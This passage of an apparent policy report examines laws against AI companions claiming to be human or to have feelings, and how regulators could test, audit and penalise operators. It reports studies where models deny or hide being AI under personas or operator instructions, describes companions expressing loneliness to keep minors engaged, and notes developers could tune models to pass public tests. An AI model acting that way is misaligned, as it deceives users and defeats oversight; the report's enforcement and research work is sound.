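| Effect-based | "No business may market or sell through a chatbot in a way likely to mislead a reasonable consumer into believing it is human." | Limited to misleading commercial speech |
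| Ban on claiming to be human | "An operator shall take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from answering falsely when a user sincerely asks whether it is human." | Covers one checkable fact and punishes only careless operators |
| Ban on claiming feelings | "An operator shall take reasonable measures to prevent its chatbot from claiming feelings, without a reasonable basis, to persuade a minor to pay or to keep using the service." | Targets a sales tactic and leaves fiction and honest uncertainty alone |
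| Ban on a feature | "Memory between sessions shall be off by default for minors, except for information needed for safety." | Avoids judging the message, though *Sorrell* leaves some risk |
| Notice | "The operator shall clearly disclose that the user is interacting with an AI system and not a human." | States an undisputed fact and lets the operator choose the words |

The clause on feelings is the least certain of these to be upheld, because it still singles out a message and because "to keep using the service" covers more than sales. A cautious legislature could limit it to payment, but the clause would then miss free apps. The clause also protects the honest answer in case D. If a court read New York's "suggesting" to cover that answer, the state would struggle to justify punishing a truthful statement that a question is open.

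### The European test

Unlike US courts, EU courts weigh a rule's benefit against its burden without first asking whether the rule is content-based. The Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression in Article 11 and the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16. Under Article 52, a law may limit either freedom if it is clear enough to count as law, respects the essence of the right, and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

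The results can differ sharply. In *Neptune Distribution* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a ban on "low in sodium" claims for certain mineral waters, even where the claim might be literally accurate, because it could mislead buyers about the water as a whole. Under that reasoning, a European ban on AI companions claiming to be lonely would have a fair chance of being upheld, at least for children. A rule requiring companions to deny all feelings would be harder to justify, since a neutral notice would achieve much the same while restricting expression less.

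### What Congress might override

A state rule that survives the First Amendment can still be pre-empted, meaning that a valid federal law conflicts with it and overrides it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act may already limit some state rules, because it bars states from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. An operator can hardly claim that someone else provided its own model's replies. A platform whose hobbyist users write the personas has a better argument, though its model still composed the false answer.

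President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't override state law by itself, and it excluded child safety from the federal pre-emption it proposed to Congress.

Congress has several competing plans for overriding state AI laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed suspending state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Their draft concerned laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It might therefore suspend a duty to test a model during training but not a rule about what a finished AI companion tells a child. A Senate draft from September would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan's *Senate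 AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)).

Bills on child safety are moving separately. The House passed a package on June 29, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) pointed to differences with the Senate's versions. A Senate committee later advanced four bills, including measures on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

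The GUARD Act would leave the most room for states. Section 7(e) of Hawley's substitute preserves any state law that is "at least as protective of users" as the federal one, but it does not specify whether to compare whole laws or single provisions. This makes the clause hard to apply to New York's law, which is stricter than the bill on general assistants but weaker on access. The bill would bar minors from AI companions, whereas New York lets them use companions that lack the banned features. Even a weaker state law might survive, because the clause does not declare such laws void and an operator could usually obey both. A sentence preserving every state requirement that an operator can meet without violating the Act would be clearer.

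The bill also has First Amendment problems. It would freeze every existing companion account until its user proved they were an adult, so adults would have to identify themselves to reach lawful speech. *Paxton* allowed such a requirement for pornography, which states may keep from children, but a companion that helps with loneliness is not in that category. The drafters evidently expect a challenge. Their findings describe protecting children from these companions as "a compelling governmental interest," the phrase that strict scrutiny requires, and a severability clause would keep the rest of the Act in force if a court struck down one part.

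The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22–0 in April 2026, but the full Senate does not appear to have voted on it since. If it does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

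## How a regulator could prove a breach

A rule achieves little if nobody can show that an operator broke it. One saved conversation may be enough to prove a breach of New York's S9051B, but rules that depend on reasonable measures, intent or users' beliefs require more evidence.

An investigator can examine the system itself in four main ways, which differ in cost and in how far they intrude on users' privacy.

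### Undercover test conversations

The cheapest method is to ask the chatbot. In case B, where an assistant playing a persona answers "yes" when a user sincerely asks if it is a person, investigators would open consumer accounts that the operator can't recognize as theirs. They would pick popular personas, chat for a few minutes and then ask. Including a sentence such as "I'm not playing anymore, I need to know" would make their sincerity hard to dispute. They would record the whole screen, including any notice, along with the date and the app's version. Two readers would then independently sort the answers by whether the chatbot said it was an AI, dodged the question or claimed to be human. For the phone agent in case A, an investigator could book an appointment and wait for the call.

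A test made up only of direct questions such as "Are you a robot?" would miss most of what people say when they are trying to identify an AI. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, collected 3,152 responses from 784 people in 49 countries. Participants read or heard part of an ambiguous conversation and gave the next thing they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31 percent of the responses were direct questions. Another 18 percent were questions about the other speaker's life ("Are you married?"), 11 percent were requests to do a task such as a video call, and 3 percent were tricks such as ordering the system to ignore its instructions. The rest did not explicitly probe.

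The regulator also has to decide in advance which questions require a truthful answer about being an AI, because otherwise an operator could dispute every transcript in court. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes questions about identity from questions about a role. A system asked "Are you a human?" should disclose that it is an AI, because the question is about identity. "Are you my girlfriend?" concerns a role, which an AI can play without denying what it is.

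Test conversations can prove that a chatbot produced a banned output or that a notice was missing. They can't show what the company intended or what ordinary users believed, and a ten-minute chat will miss behavior that develops over weeks. Many apps' terms forbid fake accounts, so a statute should expressly let investigators use such accounts. In the EU, market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, may already acquire samples under a cover identity, and the AI Act lets them do so remotely.

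When an adult investigator poses as a 14-year-old, a further problem is that no minor takes part in the conversation. New York's statute largely avoids this problem because offering the banned features without an age check is a breach whoever the user is. California's SB 1119 bases civil penalties on the number of affected children. The investigator's transcript could show that the operator's safeguards were weak, but the prosecutor would need other evidence of how many children were affected.

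### Long conversations with simulated users

The companion in case C, which tells a user that it was lonely without them, might not say this in the first ten minutes. An examiner can test for it by having a second language model play the user over perhaps 20 sessions. The examiner writes a profile for the model to follow, such as a 14-year-old who has fallen out with her friends and opens the app every evening. Another program flags remarks about loneliness, guilt or a special bond, and people read each flagged passage in context. Repeating the whole test fifty times shows whether the companion makes the remark regularly or only as a one-off.

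Memory and friendship scores depend on how much time has passed, so the operator would have to provide a test account whose clock can skip ahead. Otherwise the examiner would have to wait weeks to see how they change.

An examiner can't estimate the result of a long conversation from a short one. In *RealityTest*, the identity question came at the start of a conversation and after 5, 10 and 20 turns. On some subjects, the same model became much more likely to disclose that it was an AI as the conversation got longer. On others it became much less likely to, or showed no large change.

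This method suits bans on emotional claims and rules that require reasonable measures. But a simulated teenager may be more dramatic or more cooperative than a real one, and the operator can argue that the script provoked the remark. A second profile that never mentions loneliness would help answer that argument. Neither profile has beliefs for the companion to distort, so the test can't prove a breach of an effect-based rule.

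### Samples of real conversations

An operator's logs record what happened to actual users. They also contain some of the most private writing people produce, so a regulator should examine as little of them as possible. In one reasonable procedure, the operator searches a month of conversations for questions about the chatbot's identity, and an independent examiner draws a random sample of the results so that the operator can't choose which ones the examiner reads. Software removes names and addresses. The examiner reads the passages on the operator's computers and takes away only counts and short redacted extracts. An independent body is better suited to this than a government office, and US law on stored communications may limit what an operator can hand over without a warrant.

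Suppose the search finds 20,000 conversations, out of 10 million, in which a user asks whether the chatbot is human. The examiner reads 1,000 of them and finds a false claim to be human in 30, or 3 percent. This suggests about 600 false claims among the 20,000, with a 95 percent range of roughly 400 to 850. The examiner also reads 3,000 conversations that the search did not find, and none contains a false claim. Even so, up to 0.1 percent of those other conversations could contain one, or nearly 10,000 in all. The reliability of the estimate therefore depends on how well the search works, which the examiner should check by planting known examples for it to find.

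Logs are the best evidence of how many people a breach affected. They can also help prove a breach of an effect-based rule, because a user who writes "I thought you were real" has recorded the false belief. But most people never write this, and some apps delete conversations or keep them only on the user's phone. Users' chats also don't show what a manager intended.

### Prompts, persona files and internal tests

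A regulator usually has to prove intent and knowledge from documents, which an attorney general can generally demand before filing a suit. The investigator would first order the company to preserve its files, then ask for every dated version of the system prompt and persona files, along with test reports, user complaints and messages about the launch. The dates can show what the company knew when it released a version.

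If a persona file contains a suspicious line, investigators can also run the same model with and without that line and compare the answers. This would help to refute a company's argument that a line it admits writing had no effect.

Orrick points out that a business that licenses its chatbot from another company may have little insight into what the product can do, so the developer could hold the useful test reports. A harmless prompt doesn't show that the product complies, because a model can learn to claim feelings in training even if the prompt doesn't tell it to.

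### How often models admit to being AI

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025), first circulated as *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs*, tested sixteen open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Each model answered questions under six conditions: as a neurosurgeon, a financial advisor, a small business owner, a classical musician and a plain AI assistant, and with no persona. In each condition, each model had 50 conversations and answered four questions per conversation, on matters such as how it had acquired its knowledge. This produced 19,200 answers in total.

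The models acknowledged being an AI in 99.8 to 99.9 percent of answers when they had no persona or played a plain assistant, and in 36.2 percent when they played professionals. The average was 60.1 percent for the financial advisor and 24.0 percent for the neurosurgeon. Individual models' rates across the four professions ranged from 2.8 to 74.2 percent, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge being an AI more often. In one conversation, a model playing the neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

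None of the questions asked directly whether the model was an AI, so many of these answers omitted that fact without denying it. A regulator could still use such questions to test compliance with rules on professional licenses, because a patient who hears about a residency will assume that a doctor is speaking.

*RealityTest* gave 17 text models and 6 speech models a role, such as a bank's service agent or an AI companion, with no instruction about disclosure, and then asked them directly, using real people's questions. The models disclosed that they were AI in 8 to 92 percent of cases in text and 10 to 57 percent in speech. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate in text, while GPT-4o disclosed in 13 percent of cases and the later GPT-5.1 in 86 percent. The benchmark counts evasions as failures to disclose, so a model with a rate of 8 percent did not necessarily claim to be human in the other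 92 percent of cases. Enforcing a rule against false claims would require a separate count of those claims. The results cover only models released before the benchmark's publication in June 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

An operator's instructions can almost entirely stop a model from disclosing that it is an AI. Gausen and colleagues ran about 7,000 text and 42,000 voice tests and found that disclosure dropped substantially in role-play and could almost disappear when the prompt forbade it. In *RealityTest*, an instruction never to admit being an AI reduced disclosure by the best models to between 3 and 27 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed nearly 90 percent of the time with no role or instruction, but less than 5 percent of the time with that instruction. A regulator who tests a developer's public assistant therefore learns little about a companion app that another company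 has built on the same model.

Instructions in the prompt can also increase disclosure. Diep added the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon persona's prompt, and disclosure rose from 22.7 to 66.6 percent. With a general instruction to prioritize honesty, it was only 26.2 percent. A regulator could use this result in a dispute over whether an operator took reasonable measures, because an operator can try such a sentence in minutes. But the effect on individual models ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of nearly 90, so adding the sentence without testing it is weak evidence of reasonable measures.

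### What a clean test can show

Suppose a chatbot gives a false answer in a fraction *p* of cases. The chance that it passes all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after it passes them all, statisticians set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*. The answer is about 3/*n*, an approximation known as the rule of three.

| Clean tests in a row | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Possible false answers per million questions |
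|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Proving a breach is much easier than proving compliance, since one bad transcript can be enough under a duty of result. A chatbot that fails once in a thousand times would still pass all 300 tests in a trial 74 percent of the time. If users ask a popular assistant a million sincere questions a day, 300 clean tests are compatible with up to 10,000 false answers a day. At current failure rates, a regulator in many cases wouldn't need a large test to prove a breach. Even the most open model in *RealityTest* failed to disclose about 8 percent of the time in its assigned roles, so 300 similar questions would probably produce around 24 failures.

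The formula assumes that each test is a fresh draw from the questions real users ask. An examiner who puts 30 questions 100 times each has run 3,000 tests but tried only 30 wordings. Even if none of the 30 produces a false answer, almost a tenth of all wordings could still reliably do so. This is a serious limitation because, in *RealityTest*, question wording explained more of the variation in disclosure than the choice of model did.

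Automated grading adds its own errors. Diep used a language model to classify the answers, and its labels matched Diep's on 168 of 177 texts, or 95 percent. That is accurate enough to measure a rate of 36 percent but not to confirm a rate of 0.1 percent, because a grader that wrongly flags 1 percent of good answers would report 30 failures in 3,000 tests that had none. People have to read every flagged answer, and a sample of the others to find failures that the grader missed.

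### Where to set the pass mark

If a regulator required 3,000 tests with no failures, a product that gives a false answer only once in 5,000 times would fail by chance 45 percent of the time. A larger test that allows a few failures is fairer. With 10,000 tests and a limit of four failures, the same product would pass about 95 percent of the time, while one that gives a false answer once in 1,000 times would pass only about 3 percent.

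When users sincerely ask whether a system is human, a limit of 0.1 percent false answers is a reasonable place to start, because automated tests are cheap. Evasive answers should have a separate, looser limit. Passing the test should count as evidence of care but should not make an operator immune, since a 0.1 percent limit still allows a thousand false answers in a million. An operator that learns of a false answer should have to fix its cause even if the product passed. The limit should be set in regulations, because an agency can tighten them more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

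Claims of feeling are harder to score. Examiners may disagree about whether "I'm glad you're back" claims an emotion or is merely polite. A limit of 0.1 percent is meaningless if two examiners disagree on 10 percent of the passages. The regulator should publish examples and measure how often trained examiners agree before setting a limit.

A pass can also soon be out of date, because it applies to one model with one system prompt and one persona, and the operator may change any of them the following week. If a product changes every month, an annual audit covers one version in twelve. A short test before each update and a full test after major ones would be more useful. Operators should also keep old versions, or at least the records needed to reconstruct them, so that an investigator can test the version a complainant used.

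Operators can also train a chatbot for the test. *RealityTest* published its 573 direct written questions, which helps honest developers find faults. But a developer could train a model to answer exactly those questions correctly, and it might still claim to be human when someone types "you a real guy or what?" Volkswagen did something similar when it installed software that recognized emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while they ran. A regulator can reduce the risk by keeping a second set of questions secret, replacing it regularly and asking the questions from undercover accounts. If a chatbot does much better on the public questions than on the secret ones, its developer has probably tuned it to the test.

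### California's audits and Colorado's draft rules

California's SB 1119 requires operators of AI companions available to children to document risk assessments and publish a child safety policy, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*. A regulator can later use the assessments to show which risks the operator knew about. The policy is a public promise, so an operator that ignores it may also be deceiving customers.

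According to the digest published by CalMatters, independent auditors report whether the operator has established and followed policies to comply with the law, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury. The attorney general can obtain a copy of the report for cause, and the report then stays confidential.

The threat of perjury gives an auditor a good reason to read a company's claims before approving them. But an operator might follow an excellent written procedure and still offer a persona that tells children it is human, and an audit of policies can miss this. Auditors should therefore have to run their own conversations with the product, using questions the operator hasn't seen.

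Earlier versions of the bill gave outsiders a larger role. An analysis from the California Legislature describes annual audits with every report going to the attorney general, who could share the confidential details with prosecutors and qualified researchers. Automatic filing would let the state compare companies and notice an operator whose results are suspiciously perfect. The enacted "for cause" condition requires the attorney general to have some grounds for suspicion first, which a few dozen undercover conversations could provide. Another earlier version would have given the attorney general until January 1, 2028 to set standards for auditors and create a public complaint system. On a timetable like that, the law's main duties would apply for months before the first audit.

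Colorado's approach is to specify what counts as evidence of reasonable measures. Its chatbot law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, did not require rules, but the attorney general decided that rules would make the duties clearer (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). The attorney general proposed a first draft of the rules on August 11 (Colorado Attorney General, 2026).

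Section 11.3 of that text requires operators to use "technically feasible" measures to prevent sexual content. The state would consider whether competitors already use a safeguard and whether the operator has documented why it could do no more. The alternatives an operator should consider include not releasing the product.

Section 11.4, on emotional dependence, is closer to the problem of false beliefs. Under it, the state would ask whether the operator periodically tested its safeguards in realistic scenarios involving minors. The tests would cover a chatbot that suggests it is human, implies that only it can understand the child, or expresses loneliness or guilt to keep the child engaged. The state would also ask whether the safeguards still worked after model updates, whether the operator acted on users' reports and how promptly it fixed weaknesses. The lonely companion in case C almost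 exactly matches one of these scenarios, although an operator could argue that an isolated remark was not meant "to encourage continued engagement."

The section doesn't specify how many tests a company must run or what counts as passing. A company could run 50 conversations a year or 50,000 and claim to have tested periodically. The annual report in the August text must include figures on crisis referrals and on sexual content shown to minors, but only a general description of the methods used against emotional dependence, so operators wouldn't have to disclose how often their chatbots claimed to be human or lonely. The state could, however, demand records or a demonstration to verify anything in the report, and the operator would have 30 days to comply. The first report is due on July 1, 2027 but must cover the whole of 2027, which is an obvious mistake in the text.

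These rules were not final when the state held its public hearing on October 26. An interim draft of October 6 had replaced the August text and renumbered some sections. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, expected the final version only shortly before January 1 and asked for at least twelve months to comply. The attorney general's office had answered similar requests by promising to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Crenshaw objects that the promise is not binding and that neither "egregious" nor "intentional" is defined. The promise also means that a law based on reasonable measures may at first be enforced much like one that requires intent.

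### Who can bring a case

| Law | Who can act | Maximum amount | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, S9051B | Attorney general | $25,000 | Violation, undefined |
| California, SB 1119 | Public prosecutors; children who suffer actual harm can sue for damages | $5,000 if negligent, $15,000 if intentional | Affected child |
| California, SB 243 | Injured users | $1,000, or actual damages if greater | Violation |
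| California, Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors | $2,500 | Violation |
| Colorado, Consumer Protection Act | Attorney general and district attorneys | $20,000 | Consumer or transaction |
| Oregon, 2026 companion law | Users | $1,000 | Violation |
| EU AI Act, duty to disclose | Market surveillance authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Infringement |
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | Market surveillance authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Infringement |

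In the EU, the maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones. Authorities must weigh how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether it was intentional or negligent. A company that gives them false information risks a separate fine. Each member state chooses its own authorities, though the Commission's AI Office can take over when one company makes both the model and the product built on it. The Federal Trade Commission is weaker in one respect, because it usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It must first obtain an order, and can then seek penalties if the company breaks it.

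Users can sue without waiting for a busy attorney general to act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that users who sue under SB 243 can also seek a court order and their legal fees, which makes a $1,000 claim worth a lawyer's time. Orrick warns companies about class actions, in which many users sue together. Ten thousand users with valid claims of $1,000 each would be owed $10 million. A user also starts with good evidence in the chat transcript. But an individual can't easily show how often the chatbot fails or what the company knew until a court orders the company to disclose its records. Many suits settle or fail before then.

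### What counts as one violation

The maximum penalty depends far more on what counts as one violation than on the dollar figure in the statute. Suppose one persona made all 600 false claims in the log example, and they reached 450 teenagers in New York over 30 days. At $25,000 per violation, the maximum is $15 million if each false claim counts, $11.25 million if each user counts, $750,000 if each day counts, and $25,000 if offering the persona is a single violation.

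Courts have had to decide how to count violations under older consumer laws. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the California Supreme Court counted the people who heard the false statements, not the statements themselves. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), on the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a trial judge found about 275,000 violations, many of them in printed materials, and set the penalty at $1,250 for each. An appeals court upheld about $302 million of the total. Colorado's chatbot provisions are in Part 17 of its Consumer Protection Act, a part that *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes as newly rewritten. Under the act's general penalty clause, each consumer or transaction counts separately.

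Counting affected users is the best way to set penalties for chatbots. Under a per-message penalty, the operator of a talkative companion would pay far more than the operator of a terse one that misled the same people, while a large company could treat a single penalty per product as a minor expense. The number of affected users can also be estimated from a sample of logs. The statute should let courts rely on such an estimate and prevent an operator that failed to keep the required logs from benefiting from the uncertainty.

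Failures that an operator finds in its own tests need different treatment. If each one added to the penalty, the safest course would be to stop testing. Crenshaw suggests giving companies notice and time to fix a problem, and treating violations as "knowing" or "repeated" only if they are systemic or remain uncorrected. That is sensible for a rare false answer from a model that nobody told to lie, if the deadline is short. It would be far too generous to an operator that wrote a persona file telling its chatbot to claim to be human, because that operator knew about the problem when it wrote the file.

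## Adults who knowingly choose the illusion

In case E, an adult sets up a fiction and tells an AI companion never to break character, so each legally required reminder interrupts a story they asked for. A legislature has to decide whether this user may waive this protection and, if so, for how long. The answer depends largely on whether a companion can deceive a user by doing exactly what that user asked.

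### Belief, make-believe and feeling

Someone who answers an AI companion's "I missed you" with "I missed you too" may believe that it has feelings, but they may also be playing. A child who pours pretend tea knows the pot is empty, and an adult playing make-believe with a companion can likewise tell you at any moment what it really is. That adult has no false belief about the companion, so nobody has deceived them.

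People can also feel as if something were true while knowing it isn't. Many visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon tremble even though they trust the glass enough to step onto it. In *Alief and Belief* (2008), the philosopher Tamar Gendler calls this kind of automatic response an "alief." Similarly, someone who uses an AI companion can feel that it will be hurt if they leave while believing that it can't be. A notice does little for them because they already have the information. The feeling can still cost them money if they keep subscribing because canceling seems cruel.

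A user who began by pretending may also become less sure that they are pretending after a year of nightly conversations, and no single message marks the change. This is the main difficulty in case E, because an instruction the user gave while pretending may still affect them after they have stopped pretending.

### Novels, magic shows and open placebos

Readers cry over fictional characters without accusing the novelist of lying. If an adult may buy a novel with a lonely narrator, it is hard to see why they may not buy a companion that plays a lonely character. But a companion replies, adapts to the user and talks about real events in their life, while a novel ends and has the same text for every reader. When a companion comforts someone about their divorce, the conversation mixes fiction with the user's real life.

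A magic show is close to deception by consent, since the audience pays to be fooled about where the card is. The audience doesn't consent to being tricked out of money, so a magician who used the same skills to sell a widow a séance would exceed that consent. Users of AI companions can't easily see where their own consent ends, because a line that suits the story may also persuade them to renew their subscriptions.

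Openly labeled placebos show that people can benefit from a treatment without a false belief about what it contains. In *Placebos without Deception*, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome to take pills they knew were placebos or to take none. After three weeks, 59 percent of the first group reported adequate relief, against 35 percent of the second. An AI companion might similarly comfort people who know what it is. But a company that earns more from engagement has a reason to keep adjusting its companion to make people want more of it, which nobody does with a sugar pill.

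### What companion users say they believe

Some of the best-informed users build their own companions. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) reports interviews with ten women aged 19 to 37 who had built or modified theirs, usually by adding memory and scheduled activity to a general-purpose model. Nine described the companion as a romantic partner, and the relationships had lasted from three months to two years. One participant knew that AI has no consciousness but found that hers "feels more like a being with a soul and consciousness."

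Another volunteer had programmed her companion to wake on a timer. After one wake-up, it searched the website of a school she had once said she regretted not attending, which moved her. She knew she had written the timer, but said that "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment." Her technical knowledge had only moved her impression of a separate will to the one step her code left to the model. Ten volunteers recruited through social media can't show how common this is, but they do show that a person can understand the mechanism and still respond to it as if it were someone.

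*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Replika user who wrote "I know this is an AI, a program" but worried about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer log in. The user had read that deleting the account would erase the companion, and didn't want to risk it. Knox and colleagues describe this as a relationship with no natural endpoint. Human relationships end when people move away or die, but a companion can stay available indefinitely, and some users feel guilty for leaving it idle.

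In a survey reported in *Digital Companionship* (2025), Replika users rated their chatbot's personhood at 3.53 on average, against 2.30 among ChatGPT users, and reported much more emotional trust. People inclined to see a person in software may prefer Replika, but marketing probably contributes too. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that describing these models as companions changes which mental capacities people think they have. The study quotes Replika's slogan, "The AI companion who cares." An adult who has read that slogan may already believe the chatbot cares when they reach the consent screen, even though their consent is supposed to make that belief harmless.

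### What a month of conversations changes

Kirk and colleagues' trials of relationship-seeking chatbots provide the strongest evidence on drift. They assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk with one of five versions of a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from a cold, formal one to a warm one that simulated emotion and claimed lived experience. Another 1,506 adults had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

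After four weeks, people who used the warmer versions scored 11 percentage points higher than people who used the colder ones on whether AI seems conscious, and about 5 points higher on whether it really is conscious and has feelings. After a single conversation, the difference on the second measure was under one point and could have been chance. Even after four weeks, most participants still thought that AI is not truly conscious. It is unknown whether a year of use would change their beliefs further.

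Participants grew more attached to the AI while enjoying it less. They found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They were sadder at the end of conversations with the warmer versions, and sadness rose most in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. About 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person develops this pattern for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about emotional matters.

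These results matter for consent because someone who agrees to a fiction on the first evening does so when the companion is most appealing, before their beliefs or attachment have changed much. However, the participants did not choose a companion for themselves, and people who do may react differently.

Users say that companion chatbots comfort them, but studies have found little lasting benefit. Warmer versions briefly improved people's mood, but after a month Kirk and colleagues found no gain in emotional or social health. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, it found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. Users who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had improved their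 relationships with family and friends, but seeing it that way was not linked to their scores on a separate scale of social health. The scale may have missed a real benefit, or people who like a companion may credit it with more than it does.

Users' impressions of an AI companion also do not always rise over time. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, people who already had a companion spent four weeks with a new one. They first saw it much as they saw their own, but by the second week their views of the two had moved further apart on 16 of 22 measures, including attachment. The gap then narrowed again. A law based on the assumption that every user becomes steadily more deluded would be wrong about many of them.

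### When the companion changes

A user who consents to a fiction usually has no say in how long the company maintains it. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users who had treated the old model as a companion or a substitute for a therapist called its successors "cold" and "soulless," and OpenAI temporarily restored it for paying users. The company later announced it would end developers' access in February 2026, and the protests resumed under the hashtag #keep4o.

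Grief explains only some of the anger. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building work routines around it, and who objected to losing it without warning or choice. A regulator shouldn't treat every protest as a sign of dependence. But one researcher cited in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* warns that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make attachment a safety problem as well as a private one.

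Enforcement can cause the same loss. The remedies under New York's S9051B include shutting down a chatbot and destroying data, according to the Associated Press. If a court ordered either because an operator had failed to protect children, adults who had used the same companion lawfully could lose it too. Where the danger allows, the court could order a wind-down period for adults to save their conversations and say goodbye.

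### The ethics of deceptive robots

Philosophers argued about willing users long before language models. In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), Robert Sparrow objected to robot pets for older people even if the owners enjoyed them. He argued that owners can benefit much only by deluding themselves about what the pet is, and that people have a weak duty to see the world accurately. A liberal state can hardly fine adults for breaching such a duty. The argument applies better to companies, which should not build products whose value depends on a delusion. But the women who built their own companions describe real comfort without the false belief, which counts against Sparrow's premise that much benefit requires delusion.

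John Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* (2020) distinguishes a robot that signals a feeling it lacks from one that conceals something it can do, for example by turning its head away while a camera keeps recording. Danaher doubts that the first is really deception, since we also judge other people's feelings by their behavior, and treats the second as a kind of betrayal. One can use the distinction without accepting his view of feelings. An adult can consent to a companion that performs affection, because the performance is visible, but not to a hidden instruction to bring up loneliness just before a subscription expires.

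In *We Need to Talk about Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021), Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey focus on the person who ends up with the false belief. They argue that a robot can deceive someone even if nobody intended it to, and that how much the deception matters should depend on the harm it causes. On their account, the user in case E was not deceived on the first day but could be deceived a year later, even though the operator did only what the user asked.

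Babel and colleagues turn this debate into a draft framework with four levels, defined by what a system claims about itself.

| Level | What the system claims | Example | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | A robot vacuum that doesn't speak | Cleaning, delivery, search and rescue |
| 1 | Humanlike features, with reminders that it is a machine | "Remember, I am just a robot" | Most applications |
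| 2 | Goals of its own, without correcting the user | An exercise coach's "I believe in you!" | With a strong reason, such as health or learning |
| 3 | Emotions, desires or a lasting self | "I will miss you if you die" | Rare life-or-death cases |

Every level of the framework requires consent from the user or a guardian. Beyond getting a signature, the system should talk through its aims, the methods it may use and the risks, with examples. This is a much better model for a consent screen than a box to tick. Babel and colleagues place Replika at Level 3 because it claims to love and miss its users, and they say it is debatable whether relieving loneliness justifies this.

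The framework's top level has a problem. "I will miss you if you die" is supposed to help a suicidal person because they believe it, at least for the moment. Someone who was fully informed beforehand that the system misses nobody may not be helped by the sentence, so if it does help, their consent may not have been informed. A person could, without contradiction, agree in advance to be deceived in an emergency, as patients sometimes authorize treatment they may later refuse. But no emergency justifies deception by an everyday companion, so it needs ordinary consent, from a user who still understands the arrangement while it is going on.

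### Whether to honor the user's choice

The first argument for honoring consent is autonomy. Adults may read, watch and imagine what they like, and free-speech law gives some weight to what they wish to hear. The comfort is real to them even if questionnaires detect no lasting benefit, and people don't normally have to prove that their leisure improves their mental health. In a review of 22 ethical studies, Ferrario and colleagues also found authors who argue that humanlike chatbots can support autonomy, identity formation and recovery from trauma, although most of the studies concentrate on risks.

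If the law makes commercial companions dull enough, determined adults can build their own, perhaps without notices, safety tests or anyone to complain to. Six of the ten women Feng and colleagues interviewed had no programming experience before they started building theirs.

The most serious objection is that people consent before the attachment forms. They can't know on the first evening how hard it will be to leave, and the month-long trials suggest that attachment does form. Defenders can answer that nobody knows this when starting a friendship or a demanding hobby either, but a friend doesn't write the terms of the friendship or keep a record of what makes the other person stay. The objection justifies asking for consent again later, but not refusing to accept it the first time.

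Others worry about consent given by lonely adults. Guingrich and Graziano found that lonelier participants were no more likely to see Replika as humanlike, but people who wanted company or support at that moment were, with a correlation of 0.40. A regulator who tried to screen out lonely adults would therefore probably screen out the wrong people, and would also insult them, since lonely adults can marry and sign mortgages. It would be better to stop companies from using a user's low moment to obtain or extend consent. For example, a company should not be able to offer "never break character" mode in the middle of a distressed conversation.

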